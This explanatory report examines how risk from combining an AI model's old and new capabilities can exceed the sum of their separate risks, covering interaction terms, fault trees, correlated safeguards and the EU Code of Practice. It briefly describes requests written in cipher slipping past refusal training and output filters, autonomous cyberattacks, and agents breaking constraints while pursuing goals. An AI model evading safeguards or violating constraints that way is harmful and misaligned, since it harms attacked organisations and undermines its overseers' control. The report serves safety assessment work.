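# Non-additive risk from combining an AI model's old and new capabilities

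## Why a new AI model's risk is argued from the old one's

Non-additive risk is risk that exists only when an AI model has two or more abilities together. It comes up mostly when a new model is released, because a developer that has assessed one model usually assesses the next by starting from the old result and accounting for what has changed. This saves a great deal of work and often gives the right answer. But it can miss a harm that requires both an ability the older model already had and one that only the newer model has, because testing either ability alone will not reveal it.

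Suppose a developer has released a model that can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them. The developer judged it acceptably safe, in part because it can't stay on task for more than about an hour, so an attack on a real company still needs a skilled person to plan it and carry it from one step to the next. The model's successor is now ready. It scores about the same on cyber tests but can work unattended for twenty hours. The developer has to decide whether to release it, and how far it can rely on the assessment it already has.

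Much of that assessment still applies. If the new model's scores are the same as the old one's, the old tests are still decent evidence of how well it finds flaws. But they provide no evidence about attacks that run for most of a day without human involvement, because the older model never got that far into one.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, faced a roughly similar decision in 2026. In June, its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 had the strongest cybersecurity capabilities in the world. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, followed on September 1. The safety document released with it, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), rates its cyber performance as equal to or better than Mythos 5's and lists long-horizon agentic work (long, many-step tasks that a model does by itself) among the largest gains. Unlike in the invented example, the older model was already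 good at long tasks, and both abilities improved together.

### Capabilities, scenarios and safety cases

A *capability* is something a model can do when it tries, such as finding a flaw in a web server. A *propensity* is what the model tends to do with its capabilities. For example, an older and a newer model may find flaws equally well, while only the newer one exploits a flaw that nobody asked it to touch. An *affordance* is something the surrounding system lets a model do. If the older model is given a browser, a stored password or ten times the computing time, its capabilities stay the same, but it can reach things it could not reach before.

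A *hazard scenario* describes one way a model's use or behaviour could lead to a particular harm. For example, a criminal with little training directs the model at a hospital's network, and the model breaks in and locks the patient records. *Risk* combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. If a scenario has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in a year and would cost 50 million dollars, the expected cost is 50,000 dollars a year. A successor that raises the chance to three in a thousand triples the expected cost. Developers seldom have figures this good for their worst scenarios and often grade the risk in words such as "low" and "very low".

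A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety case for the older model above might be that it can find flaws but cannot sustain a plan long enough to attack a company alone, and that its safeguards stop most malicious requests, so general sale is acceptable. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally adopted it in 1965. They stress that engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system goes out of service. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) likewise describes a continuing process in which developers revisit their assumptions as capabilities change. On this view, developers re-examine the existing argument when they release a new model.

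A *comparative claim* is a claim that a model is no riskier than a *reference model*, or riskier by a stated amount. The reference model is often the *predecessor*, the earlier model whose risk the developer has already assessed and from which the argument starts. It need not be the model that the new one directly replaces. For example, Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, was an upgrade to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 uses Fable 5 as the reference for alignment risk, the risk that a model works against the intentions of the people in charge of it. (Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with stricter safeguards.) Anthropic had assessed Fable 5's alignment risk as very low. It found Opus 5 no more capable overall, saw no new worrying alignment properties, and found nothing in the model's ability to act covertly that lowered its confidence. It concluded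 that Opus 5's alignment risk was also very low.

That chain of reasoning compares the models' overall capability, but Opus 5 was ahead of Fable 5 on some evaluations. An overall comparison can't show whether a given hazard scenario requires the abilities in which Opus 5 was ahead.

### The additive argument

In the *additive argument*, a new model's risk equals its predecessor's risk plus the separate risk of each added capability:

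R(new) = R(old) + r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ

R(old) is the risk the developer has already assessed. The term r₁ is the risk the first added ability would bring by itself, r₂ is the same for the second, and so on up to rₙ.

For the successor that can work for twenty hours, R(old) covers the cyber skill and r₁ covers long unattended work. To estimate r₁, the developer asks what a model might do wrong just by working for a long time, such as running up a computing bill, deleting files it should have kept, or drifting from its instructions. If tests on ordinary office and programming tasks show that these problems are rare and easy to fix, then r₁ is small, R(new) is barely above R(old), and the developer releases the model. A developer reasons this way, even without writing out the sum, when it tests the new ability, finds the risk tolerable, and carries the old conclusion over.

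### Why developers reason this way

The most obvious reason is the short time between releases. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, Opus 5 on July 24, Mythos 5.1 on September 1, and the next version on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The gaps between these releases were 45, 39 and 69 days.

A full assessment is hard to complete in such a gap. Anthropic's comprehensive Risk Report of August 2026 ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the company publishes such a report every three to six months rather than with each model. When a significantly more capable model comes out in between, the company publishes an analysis of that model's risks, which may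 discuss, for example, how its capabilities and propensities change the earlier analyses. Some of the underlying studies are slow because they need human participants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise for the November model in which 32 participants worked on 16-hour tasks in two scientific scenarios and graders scored their reports. For models that do not push the frontier, Anthropic may leave out uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task, reasoning that they would probably not change the risk assessment.

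A careful update to an old assessment may well be better evidence than a rushed new one. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it finished a round of evaluations in 2024 three days after a three-month deadline, because its staff were still improving how they drew out the model's full abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work.

Much of the old evidence still applies to the new model. The company released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, so much of what it had learned about those safeguards was still useful. Starting from nothing at each release would discard that knowledge.

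The old model's risk estimate can change, however. In September Anthropic rated alignment risk as low, no longer very low. The change went back to the August Risk Report and reflected greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. An error in R(old) carries over into R(new), so doubt about a "very low" starting rating also applies to any comparison based on it.

Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these documents release by release, objects instead that the marginal assessments come down to judgement, because the numbers go up a little and the company decides whether a threshold has been crossed. He thinks most of the resulting decisions are good, but he doubts that the method would identify in advance the release at which a run of modest gains turns into a step change.

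### How a safety case uses the comparison

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, reviewed 112 studies and sorted the parts of a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. One type of claim, which they call a marginal safety claim, is comparative. Developers make it when they cannot quantify a system's absolute safety but can infer its relative safety, for example that it is at least as safe as the version deployed before it.

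Two types of argument can support the claim. In a comparative argument, the developer shows that the new system does no worse than the old one on defined measures of safety. In a comparison-based argument, the developer shows that the two systems are alike and concludes that the new one is safe because the old one is. Lee and colleagues regard such arguments as central to model updates. In their pattern for a system that keeps changing, the top claim is that the system remains acceptably safe after the update. They support this claim with a formal procedure for making changes, a comparison with the prior version on safety benchmarks, running indicators that stay within preset limits, and an audit trail.

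One of their illustrations has almost the same form as the release decision above. A new language model is an update of two earlier versions that have both been used safely for over a year. The new version meets or exceeds their scores on safety benchmarks. The developer infers that the new version is safe.

The year of safe use is evidence about the older models, with the abilities they had and the ways people used them. The benchmark scores are evidence about both generations, but only on the tasks in the benchmark, and a task written for a model that can work for an hour doesn't test whether a newer model can work for twenty. The record of safe use can also be much shorter than a year. Fable 5 had been on general release for 45 days when Anthropic used it as the reference for Opus 5.

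Lee and colleagues classify this example as inductive reasoning, which generalises from observed cases. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) uses the same form of reasoning when it claims that experience with prior models makes severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment unlikely in the current ones. The report also lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. The strength of an inductive argument depends on the range of cases behind it, and newer models do not reliably behave as well as their predecessors. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compares older and newer models from nine product families on the same 40 scenarios, and records how often an agent breaks a constraint while pursuing its goal. The rate fell in five families and rose in four. The largest rises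 were 22.8 percentage points for Grok and 14.9 for GPT, both too large to attribute to sampling error. These figures concern propensity, not capability, but they are enough to rule out assuming by default that a newer model is at least as safe as its predecessor.

Statistical reasoning estimates the difference in risk with a margin of error. Lee and colleagues define marginal risk as the risk of the new arrangement minus the risk of the old, and ask for a non-inferiority test, in which the difference must stay within a chosen tolerance at a chosen level of confidence. Their pattern for updates is worded more loosely, as "no statistically significant degradation", so an update can pass this test and fail the first. Suppose the older model fails 2 of 100 safety trials and the newer one fails 5 of 100. The difference is not statistically significant, so the update passes the looser test. But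 the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about two percentage points to a rise of about eight, so the update would fail a non-inferiority test with a tolerance of three points.

Even careful authors can confuse the difference between two rates with the level of one of them. In a worked case using 200 synthetic tenders, Lee and colleagues found that inconsistency between reviewers was 3.0 percent with two people and 2.8 percent with one person and an AI model, a difference of 0.2 points, or less than one tender. They then compared the 2.8 percent, rather than the difference, with their tolerance of 5 percent.

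If a developer runs both models through a whole hazard scenario, the measured difference between them includes any effects the abilities have in combination. The additive argument estimates this difference with the sum r₁ + r₂ + … instead of measuring it directly.

Lee and colleagues illustrate analogical reasoning with a new diagnostic tool that has the same architecture and data checks as one that hospitals have used safely for two years. Only the interface has changed, so the developer infers that the new tool is safe. They also warn that analogies weaken as systems diverge in architecture or context. Interface changes need scrutiny when a model acts through tools, because a new interface may give the model new ways to act. For some hazard scenarios, a successor with an identical architecture but a newly connected browser is a different system.

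None of these inferences alone justifies adding the risks. The developer must also assume that each ability contributes to risk separately, so that r₁ is the same whether the model that gains the ability is a novice at break-ins or an expert. Older engineering practice uses a similar premise, which Lee and colleagues state as "if all components are safe, the system is safe". They consider such deduction insufficient on its own for AI, but their proposal still builds a safety case from modules that a developer can update independently. That works as long as no claim in one module depends on the absence of an ability that another module covers.

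In the release decision above, the older model was acceptable partly because a skilled person had to join the steps of an attack together. The successor can join them itself. But R(old) still has the value it had when the person was necessary, and r₁ comes from twenty-hour runs of office work, so neither term accounts for this change.

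## When risks add up and when they do not

The amount missing from that sum has an exact definition. Let R(S) be the expected harm per year from a model with the set of capabilities S, holding everything else fixed: the model's propensities, its tools and access, its safeguards and its users. For two capabilities A and B there are four values to compare, and the *interaction term* combines them:

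I(A, B) = R(A and B) − R(A) − R(B) + R(neither)

The formula adds R(neither) at the end because R(A) and R(B) each include any harm a model does without either ability, so subtracting both removes that harm twice.

Epidemiologists use the same formula to test whether two causes of a disease work together. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, call an interaction super-additive when the result is positive and sub-additive when it is negative. When the result is zero, the additive argument is correct.

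### An example with four models

This example returns to the cyber model and its successor, with invented figures for expected harm per year. A basic model with neither cyber skill nor autonomy (here, the ability to work unattended for many hours) causes no harm. The older cyber model, which has the skill but not the autonomy, causes $2 million in harm because criminals who already know how to attack a network use it to work faster. An office assistant that has the autonomy but can barely find security flaws causes $1 million through deleted files and runaway computing bills. The successor has both abilities and causes $23 million.

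A developer using the additive argument adds 1 for autonomy to the older model's 2 and expects the successor's risk to be 3. Its risk is actually 23, so the interaction term is 23 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 20. This term comes from a scenario that none of the other three models makes possible, in which a criminal with no training tells the successor to attack a company and it carries out the whole attack overnight on its own. A one-in-ten chance each year of a wave of such attacks costing 200 million dollars would account for the full 20.

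The older model's clean record is evidence only about the 2. That model can't carry out an overnight attack, so its record would look the same even after ten years on sale, whether the interaction term was 20 or 0.

A separate test of autonomy on office work is evidence only about the 1, even if the developer runs it on the successor, which has both abilities. More of these tasks would make the estimate of the 1 more precise but give no evidence about the 20.

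The statistical model that VanderWeele and Knol use makes the reason plain. They write the risk as

α₀ + α₁g + α₂e + α₃eg

where g and e each equal 1 if a factor is present and 0 if it is absent. The coefficient α₃ is the interaction term. In any observation with only one of the factors, the product eg is zero, so every possible value of α₃ fits the data equally well. A developer has to observe the two abilities together, or else give a reason, from the way the harm comes about, to think that the combination adds nothing.

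Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two safe sets of capabilities can be unsafe together. The proof needs no numbers, only two capabilities and one forbidden outcome that a system can reach only with both. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics is not new and that security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine minor privileges. The theorem does not show how often safe sets become unsafe when combined. Spera also examined 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6 percent contained a step that required several capabilities jointly. The tasks were mostly mundane, so this figure suggests that such dependencies are common in general, but it does not estimate how many combinations are dangerous.

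### Adding scenarios instead of capabilities

The developer can correctly arrive at the same 23 million dollars by adding up the expected harm from each hazard scenario instead of each capability. The table splits each model's expected harm by scenario.

| Model | Break-ins with a skilled criminal | Errors on long tasks | Unattended attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
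| Older cyber model | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Office assistant | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Successor | 2 | 1 | 20 | 23 |

The successor's correct total is the sum of the entries in its row. Adding the older cyber model's total to the office assistant's gives 3, which is too low because unattended attacks contribute nothing to either total.

Summing over scenarios is sound because the chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances (*Boole's inequality*). Suppose three scenarios have chances of 4, 3 and 10 percent in a year. The chance that at least one occurs is at most 17 percent. It is about 16.2 percent if they are independent, and 10 percent if the two rarer ones only happen in years when the third does. The developer can rely on the 17 percent limit without knowing how the scenarios are related. The expected total harm is exactly the sum of the expected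 losses from each scenario, as long as the developer counts each loss once.

That guarantee does not hold for capabilities, because they are not events and a scenario may require several of them. Adding up the risk from each capability gives the correct total if each scenario depends on only one capability, as the break-ins and long-task errors in the table do.

But Boole's inequality covers only the scenarios on the list. A developer who lists scenarios by considering one ability at a time may well include the break-ins and the errors, miss the unattended attacks, and get 3 again. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, that traditional risk assessment assumes engineers can identify most ways of failing in advance. They think this assumption is a poor fit for general-purpose AI in open-ended settings.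 Better methods for finding scenarios help, but a developer can rarely prove that a list is complete.

A developer who keeps the old list of scenarios also has to estimate the chance of each one again for a model with all of the successor's abilities. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes pairs of system features that enable a new route to harm from pairs that amplify an existing one. Suppose autonomy also lets skilled criminals attack three times as many companies as they could with the older model. The harm from assisted break-ins rises from 2 to 6, and the interaction term rises from 20 to 24, with no new scenario on the list.

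Real predecessors have many abilities, which makes the additive argument harder to defend. If the older model has abilities A and B and the newer one adds C, the increase in risk is

R(A, B, C) − R(A, B) = r(C) + I(A, C) + I(B, C) + I(A, B, C)

The additive argument includes only r(C), the risk of C on its own. The last term is the risk present only when all three abilities occur together. A single new ability has 1,023 possible interaction terms with ten older ones. Most of these are probably zero or close to it, since combining better poetry with better arithmetic, for example, adds little or no risk.

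The terms for pairs can all be zero while the term for three is large. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of advanced logical reasoning, detailed cybersecurity knowledge and privileged access to a system (which this report calls an affordance). Together these could allow sophisticated attack planning that would not be possible with any two of them. Suppose an older model has the reasoning and the knowledge, and its developer has tested it thoroughly. If the newer version also has an administrator's password, tests of the password with reasoning alone and with knowledge alone could both find nothing dangerous.

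### AND gates and OR gates

Engineers use *fault trees* to record which combinations of causes lead to a harm. They start from the harm, called the top event, and work backwards, asking what would directly cause each event. Two kinds of gate join the causes. An OR gate's output occurs if any of its inputs occurs, and an AND gate's output occurs only if all of them do.

NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) uses a pair of water pumps as an example. If either pump can supply enough water, the flow stops only when both fail, so the engineer draws an AND gate. If the system needs both pumps, the flow stops when either fails, so the engineer draws an OR gate. Suppose each pump independently has a 1 percent chance of failing. The chance of losing the flow is then 0.01 percent if either pump is enough and 1.99 percent, about 200 times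 as high, if both are needed.

In a fault tree for the cyber example, the top event is "an attacker uses the model to lock a company's records". Leaving aside safeguards and motives, this event has two requirements, connected by an AND gate. The model must find and exploit a flaw, and someone or something must join the steps into a complete attack. The second requirement has an OR gate below it because either a skilled criminal or a model that can work unattended can do this.

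With the older cyber model, the attack happens only if a skilled criminal is available. The successor adds autonomy as another input to the OR gate, so the attack can go ahead without a skilled criminal. The office assistant also has autonomy, but it can't exploit the flaw, so the AND gate blocks the attack. Engineers call the smallest combinations that are enough to cause the top event, here the attack, *minimal cut sets*. The two here are cyber skill with a skilled criminal and cyber skill with autonomy. The additive argument treats every capability as a separate input to one OR gate.

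In the foreword to NASA's handbook, Stamatelatos and colleagues write that severe scenarios can emerge from several events that are each likely and nearly benign, and that these scenarios are often worse for safety than a single rare disaster. They also warn against building a fault tree by patching together analyses of individual components. An analyst who examines one component at a time picks the starting causes without a structure that relates them to each other, so the patched tree may omit important causes or join them incorrectly. Assessing an AI model one capability at a time has much the same weakness.

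A fault tree can also be incomplete. Wisakanto and colleagues note that AI systems can actively generate failure paths missing from an engineer's diagram. A tree is most useful for working out what a known scenario requires and whether the new model supplies a part that was previously missing.

### Long chains of steps

Many harmful tasks require a long series of steps, all of which must succeed. Small differences in how reliably two models complete each step can therefore become very large differences in how likely they are to complete the whole task.

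Suppose an attack has 20 independent steps, and the older model completes each step 90 percent of the time and the newer one 99 percent. The older model completes the whole attack with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, and the newer one with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. A *component test*, which examines one step on its own, would show an improvement of nine percentage points, while an *end-to-end test*, which covers the whole attack, would show an almost sevenfold increase in the success rate.

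The newer model doesn't have to be better at any individual step. Suppose it also succeeds 90 percent of the time at each step, but notices when a step has failed and tries once more. It then fails a step only if both attempts fail, which happens 1 percent of the time. As a result, it completes the attack 82 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for a model that is equally skilled at each step but doesn't retry.

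Retrying does little for a model without the skill. A model that succeeds at each step half the time has about a one-in-a-million chance of completing all 20 steps, and one retry per step raises that to only 0.3 percent. A developer could therefore measure what retrying adds to a weak model, find 0.3 percentage points, and add this to the skilled older model's 12 percent. But a skilled model that retries succeeds 82 percent of the time, about 69 percentage points more than that sum. This difference is the interaction term, and it follows from multiplying the success rates of the steps, without assuming any special danger in the combination.

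These figures assume that the steps are independent, that the second attempt is as likely to work as the first, and that a failure does no lasting damage. In a real break-in, a failed attempt might alert the defenders. Jackson and colleagues also criticise simple risk models that treat variables as independent, even though the success of later stages in a multi-stage cyberattack depends on earlier ones.

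If the steps aren't independent, the older model's chance of completing the whole attack can be higher or lower than 12 percent. Suppose every step works on nine targets out of ten and no step works on the tenth, which has much stronger defences. Each step then has an average success rate of 90 percent, and so does the whole attack. If we know only that each of 20 steps succeeds 90 percent of the time, the chance of completing them all could be anything from 0 to 90 percent. At 99 percent per step, it could be anything from 80 to 99 percent. Testing the steps separately can't narrow these ranges, however many trials the developer runs.

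*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar point without the arithmetic. Strong performance on a reasoning task does not show that a model can plan or execute reliably, but several moderate abilities may be enough for it to act effectively in a suitable workflow. A newer model with no outstanding scores may therefore deserve more concern than an older one with a single outstanding score.

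### Safeguards that fail together

Safeguards also form an AND gate, since a malicious request gets through only if all of them miss it. Suppose an older model is trained to refuse malicious requests, and a separate filter blocks its dangerous answers. Each safeguard misses 5 percent of malicious requests. Multiplying the two rates gives the share that gets through only if the misses are independent. In that case, it is 0.25 percent, or 25 in every 10,000.

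That is correct only if the failures are independent. When the training and the filter each miss 5 percent of requests, the share that gets past both can be anywhere from 0, if the filter catches everything the training misses, to 5 percent, or 500 in every 10,000, if both miss exactly the same requests. The developer's multiplied figure could therefore be too low by a factor of 20. Stamatelatos and colleagues' redundant pumps have a similar weakness if both draw from the same tank, because an empty tank stops both.

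A new ability can create this kind of dependence. Suppose the older model's two safeguards, refusal training and a filter on its answers, fail independently. The successor is fluent in ciphers, which the older model could not follow. Some users now write malicious requests in cipher and ask for the answers in cipher too. The refusal training included hardly any such requests, and the filter can't read the answers. If the developer tests each safeguard separately on a new mix of malicious requests, each may still miss 5 percent, as before. But they now mostly miss the same requests, so the number that get past both could rise from 25 in 10,000 to nearly 500. A separate test of the cipher ability, using harmless puzzles, would not reveal this increase.

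### The choice of scale: asbestos and smoking

So far, an interaction has meant that the combined effect differs from the sum of the separate effects. It can also mean that the combined effect differs from their product, and the same data can show an interaction by one definition but not the other. The standard example is lung cancer in people exposed to asbestos, tobacco smoke or both.

In 1979, Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman published a study of US insulation workers that included 276 deaths from lung cancer. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* reports the results as multiples of the risk for non-smokers without asbestos exposure. The risk was 5.17 times as high with asbestos alone, 10.85 times with smoking alone, and about 53 times with both. If the extra risks added up, the last figure would be about 15, made up of 1 for the base risk, roughly 10 for smoking and 4 for asbestos. The actual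 figure was about 38 higher, and that excess is the interaction. If the risks multiplied, the figure would be 5.17 × 10.85, or about 56, which is very close to the actual result.

Other data show a smaller combined effect. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk*, a meta-analysis of 17 studies, pooled the cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, and found relative risks of 2.72 for asbestos, 6.42 for smoking and 8.90 for both. Adding the excess risks would give a relative risk of about 8.1, and multiplying the relative risks would give about 17.5, so the combined risk was much closer to additive. In the case-control studies, which compare people who have the disease with people who don't, the relative risk for both was 8.70, which is above the 6.35 expected from addition and compatible with the 9.6 expected from multiplication.

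Individual cohorts disagree as well. According to *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking*, a study of British asbestos workers found an interaction on the additive scale, while a study of Quebec miners and millers found none on either the additive or the multiplicative scale. The Quebec result can't be literally true if both exposures raise the risk, because, as VanderWeele and Knol explain, the combined effect of two factors can't equal both the sum and the product of their separate effects. A study that finds no interaction on either scale probably had too few deaths, or too small an effect from asbestos, to tell the sum from the product. A developer who finds "no significant interaction" in a small test of two models should be equally cautious about concluding that there is none.

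The figure of 53 is therefore good evidence that the combined effect of two causes can far exceed the sum of their separate effects, but the figure is not fixed. Similarly, a developer cannot assume that an interaction measured with one pair of models, or in one setting, will be the same size in another.

For a safety decision, the additive scale is the right one, because it measures how many people are harmed. VanderWeele and Knol use figures from a different asbestos study, published by Hilt and colleagues in 1986. The risk of lung cancer was 0.11 percent with neither exposure, 0.67 percent with asbestos, 0.95 percent with smoking and 4.50 percent with both. The interaction is positive on the additive scale, at 2.99 percentage points, but negative on the multiplicative scale, because the combined risk is 0.78 times what multiplying the two relative risks would give.

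Suppose a health authority can prevent asbestos exposure for 1,000 people. It would prevent about 35 cancers by helping smokers and between five and six by helping non-smokers, even though asbestos multiplies the risk by about 4.7 for smokers and 6.1 for non-smokers.

A developer could make the same mistake with AI models by finding that autonomy triples the expected harm from every model, weak or strong, and concluding that it doesn't interact with cyber skill. That is true only on the multiplicative scale. Tripling takes a weak older model from 1 to 3 and a strong newer one from 20 to 60, so autonomy adds 2 in one case and 40 in the other. Risk grades can hide this difference. If each step up, such as from "very low" to "low", stands for ten times as much risk, then adding one grade for autonomy multiplies the risk by ten, and the harm this adds depends on where the model started. In the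 example of the four models, the interaction can't be measured on the multiplicative scale, because that would mean dividing by the basic model's risk, which is zero.

A large enough excess on the additive scale can also show that some cases required both causes. In the 1986 figures, the risks from asbestos alone and smoking alone sum to 1.62 percent. If everyone who developed cancer after both exposures would also have developed it after just one, then by Boole's inequality the combined risk could be at most 1.62 percent, but it was 4.50 percent. So, if the figures reflect real effects and not other differences between the groups, at least 2.88 percent of people with both exposures developed cancer only because they had both. Similarly, if the older cyber model breaks into 2 of 100 practice networks, the office assistant into 1, and the successor into 23, then the successor needed the combination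 of capabilities to break into at least 20 of them, assuming that luck did not affect the results.

### When the sum is too high

Interaction terms can also be negative, in which case the additive argument overstates the risk. This can happen when two abilities are different ways of causing the same harm. Suppose an older model helps criminals break into companies by finding software flaws, causing expected losses of 4 million dollars a year. A newer model can also write convincing emails that trick staff into giving up their passwords, which by itself would cause another 4 million in expected losses. But the criminals mostly go after the same companies, and a company whose records are already locked loses little more from a second break-in. The combined expected losses are 5 million dollars rather than 8 million, so the interaction term is −3 million.

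Scenarios in a list can overlap in the same way. A developer who lists "theft through a software flaw" and "theft through a stolen password" may count one theft twice if the attackers used both. PTC's *Explicit Modeling*, part of the documentation for a reliability program, warns that summing the chances of overlapping cut sets can overstate the chance of the top event. The error is usually negligible when the chances are small. If two independent scenarios each have a 1 percent chance, the sum is 2 percent and the true chance of at least one is 1.99 percent. At 50 percent each, the sum is 100 percent and the true chance is 75 percent. Overstating the risk is usually the safer error in a release decision, although it could lead a developer to hold back a useful model.

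A new ability can also prevent harm. Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish hazards of incompetence, in which a system fails at something people want, from hazards of competence, in which it succeeds at something they don't want. Suppose an older office assistant causes 1 million dollars of damage a year by deleting files it should have kept. Its successor checks with the user before deleting anything, and the damage falls to 0.3 million. Checking causes no harm by itself, so under the additive argument the successor would still cause 1 million dollars of damage. The interaction term is therefore −0.7 million.

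Some of the formal tools exclude this possibility. In Spera's framework, every subset of a safe set of capabilities is also safe, so removing an ability can never make a system more dangerous. This assumption is reasonable for routes to a forbidden outcome, but it doesn't hold for a model that makes more mistakes once it can no longer check its work. *Moving from two- to multi-way interactions among binary risk factors*, which extends the additive measure from two factors to several, also requires that no factor be protective.

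The same ability can reduce one kind of hazard and increase another. A model that catches its own mistakes deletes fewer files by accident, but it also completes more of a 20-step attack. Suppose an older model causes 3 million dollars of harm a year, with 2 million from break-ins by criminals who use it and 1 million from its own errors. Its successor catches more mistakes, so harm from errors falls to 0.3 million, but harm from break-ins rises to 2.7 million because fewer of the criminals' attempts fail. The total is still 3 million, and a developer who looks only at the total will conclude that nothing has changed. Wisakanto and colleagues group scenarios by the kind of harm and advise against reducing an assessment to a single figure for the whole system. With separate figures, the developer would see that harm from break-ins has risen by 35 percent.

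## Choosing the older model to compare with

How dangerous a new model looks depends heavily on which older model the developer compares it with. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and counted the exploits that would let an intruder run any code they liked. Opus 5 produced 99, about 50 times as many as the 2 from Opus 4.8, the model it upgrades, but a quarter fewer than the 132 from Mythos 5, the strongest model Anthropic had already assessed.

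Both comparisons are accurate. The comparison with Opus 4.8 shows what changes in the underlying model when customers upgrade. The comparison with Mythos 5 helps Anthropic reuse an old assessment, because it suggests that the new model can't do anything in this domain that the company hasn't already considered. That inference is sound only if Mythos 5 also had everything else that a given harm requires.

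### One older model or several

Suppose an older model is at least as good as the newer one at everything, and has the same propensities, tools, safeguards and users. Every hazard scenario open to the newer model was also open to the older one, so R(new) is at most R(old). This limit covers all the interaction terms, because the older model also had these abilities in combination. The developer doesn't need to know which combinations are dangerous, but it does need a correct figure for R(old). It also has to assume that the older model has no extra ability that prevents harm, the way checking with the user did for the office assistant that deleted files.

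The limit no longer holds when the developer compares the successor with two older models. In the example of the four models, the successor has the cyber skill of one older model and the autonomy of another, so for each ability the developer can point to an older model that was just as good. But the older models cause $2 million and $1 million of harm a year, and the successor causes $23 million.

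Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model released in June 2026, comes close to the sound version of this argument. Anthropic had already decided that Mythos 5 could not replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and Sonnet 5 scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated test of research ability. Sonnet 5 made a piece of low-level code run 285 times as fast, compared with 431 times for Mythos 5, and passed 76 percent of the harder tests in a compiler-writing task, compared with 85 percent. Anthropic concluded that its analysis of Mythos 5 "bounds the case" for Sonnet 5. This conclusion holds to the extent that the tests cover the abilities that matter.

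Opus 5, released a month later, did not fit the same pattern. In Anthropic's tests, it beat Mythos 5 at speeding up the code (449 times against 431) and at a hard version of a task on training language models faster (14.2 times against 8.4), but did worse at writing the compiler (81 percent against 85). Opus 5 scored 162.1 and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on an index that pools results from many benchmarks, a difference well within the margin of error. Two models with equal averages can have different strengths, so neither one's assessment sets a limit for the other. Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on its staff's experience of working with Opus 5, which is direct evidence about the new model and doesn't require comparison with an older one. In that experience, Opus 5 did not seem close to replacing senior researchers.

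### The EU's tests for a similar model

The EU's rules for choosing an older model and relying on it are part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. The relevant chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies only to the most advanced models and concerns *systemic risks*, large-scale risks specific to such models. Developers must always consider four of these: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

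Before putting a model on the market, a developer must identify its systemic risks, analyse each one, decide whether the risk is acceptable, and add safeguards if it is not. The developer does not have to repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Appendix 2 of the chapter allows a larger reduction in this work for a model that closely resembles one already on the market.

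The older model must first qualify as a *safe reference model* for the risk in question. The developer must have taken the model through the full process, found its systemic risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing such models, unless the model was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. The developer must also know enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, propensities, affordances and safeguards, a condition the chapter treats as met for the developer's own models. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think that the model's risks are unacceptable.

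The exception for models from before July 2025 means that R(old) can be presumed rather than established by evidence. The most advanced models on the EU market at the time included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Today's leading models are so much more capable that they could hardly count as similar to any of these, so the exception now matters mainly for smaller models.

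A new model counts as *similarly safe or safer* if it passes three tests:

- In the scenario test, the developer identifies the new model's systemic risks and does not reasonably foresee any risk scenario that is materially different from those of the reference model.
- In the benchmark test, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on light-weight benchmarks of both general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. The developer may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
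- In the known-difference test, the developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk has risen.

The cyber model and its successor show how a new combination of capabilities could get past the benchmark test. The two models have the same cyber scores, but the successor can work alone for twenty hours. If the general benchmarks consist of short tasks, this ability will hardly affect the scores, and the successor will pass. If they include long tasks, its score will rise and it should fail. But the developer might call the increase minor, on the grounds that autonomy on its own adds only $1 million of harm a year.

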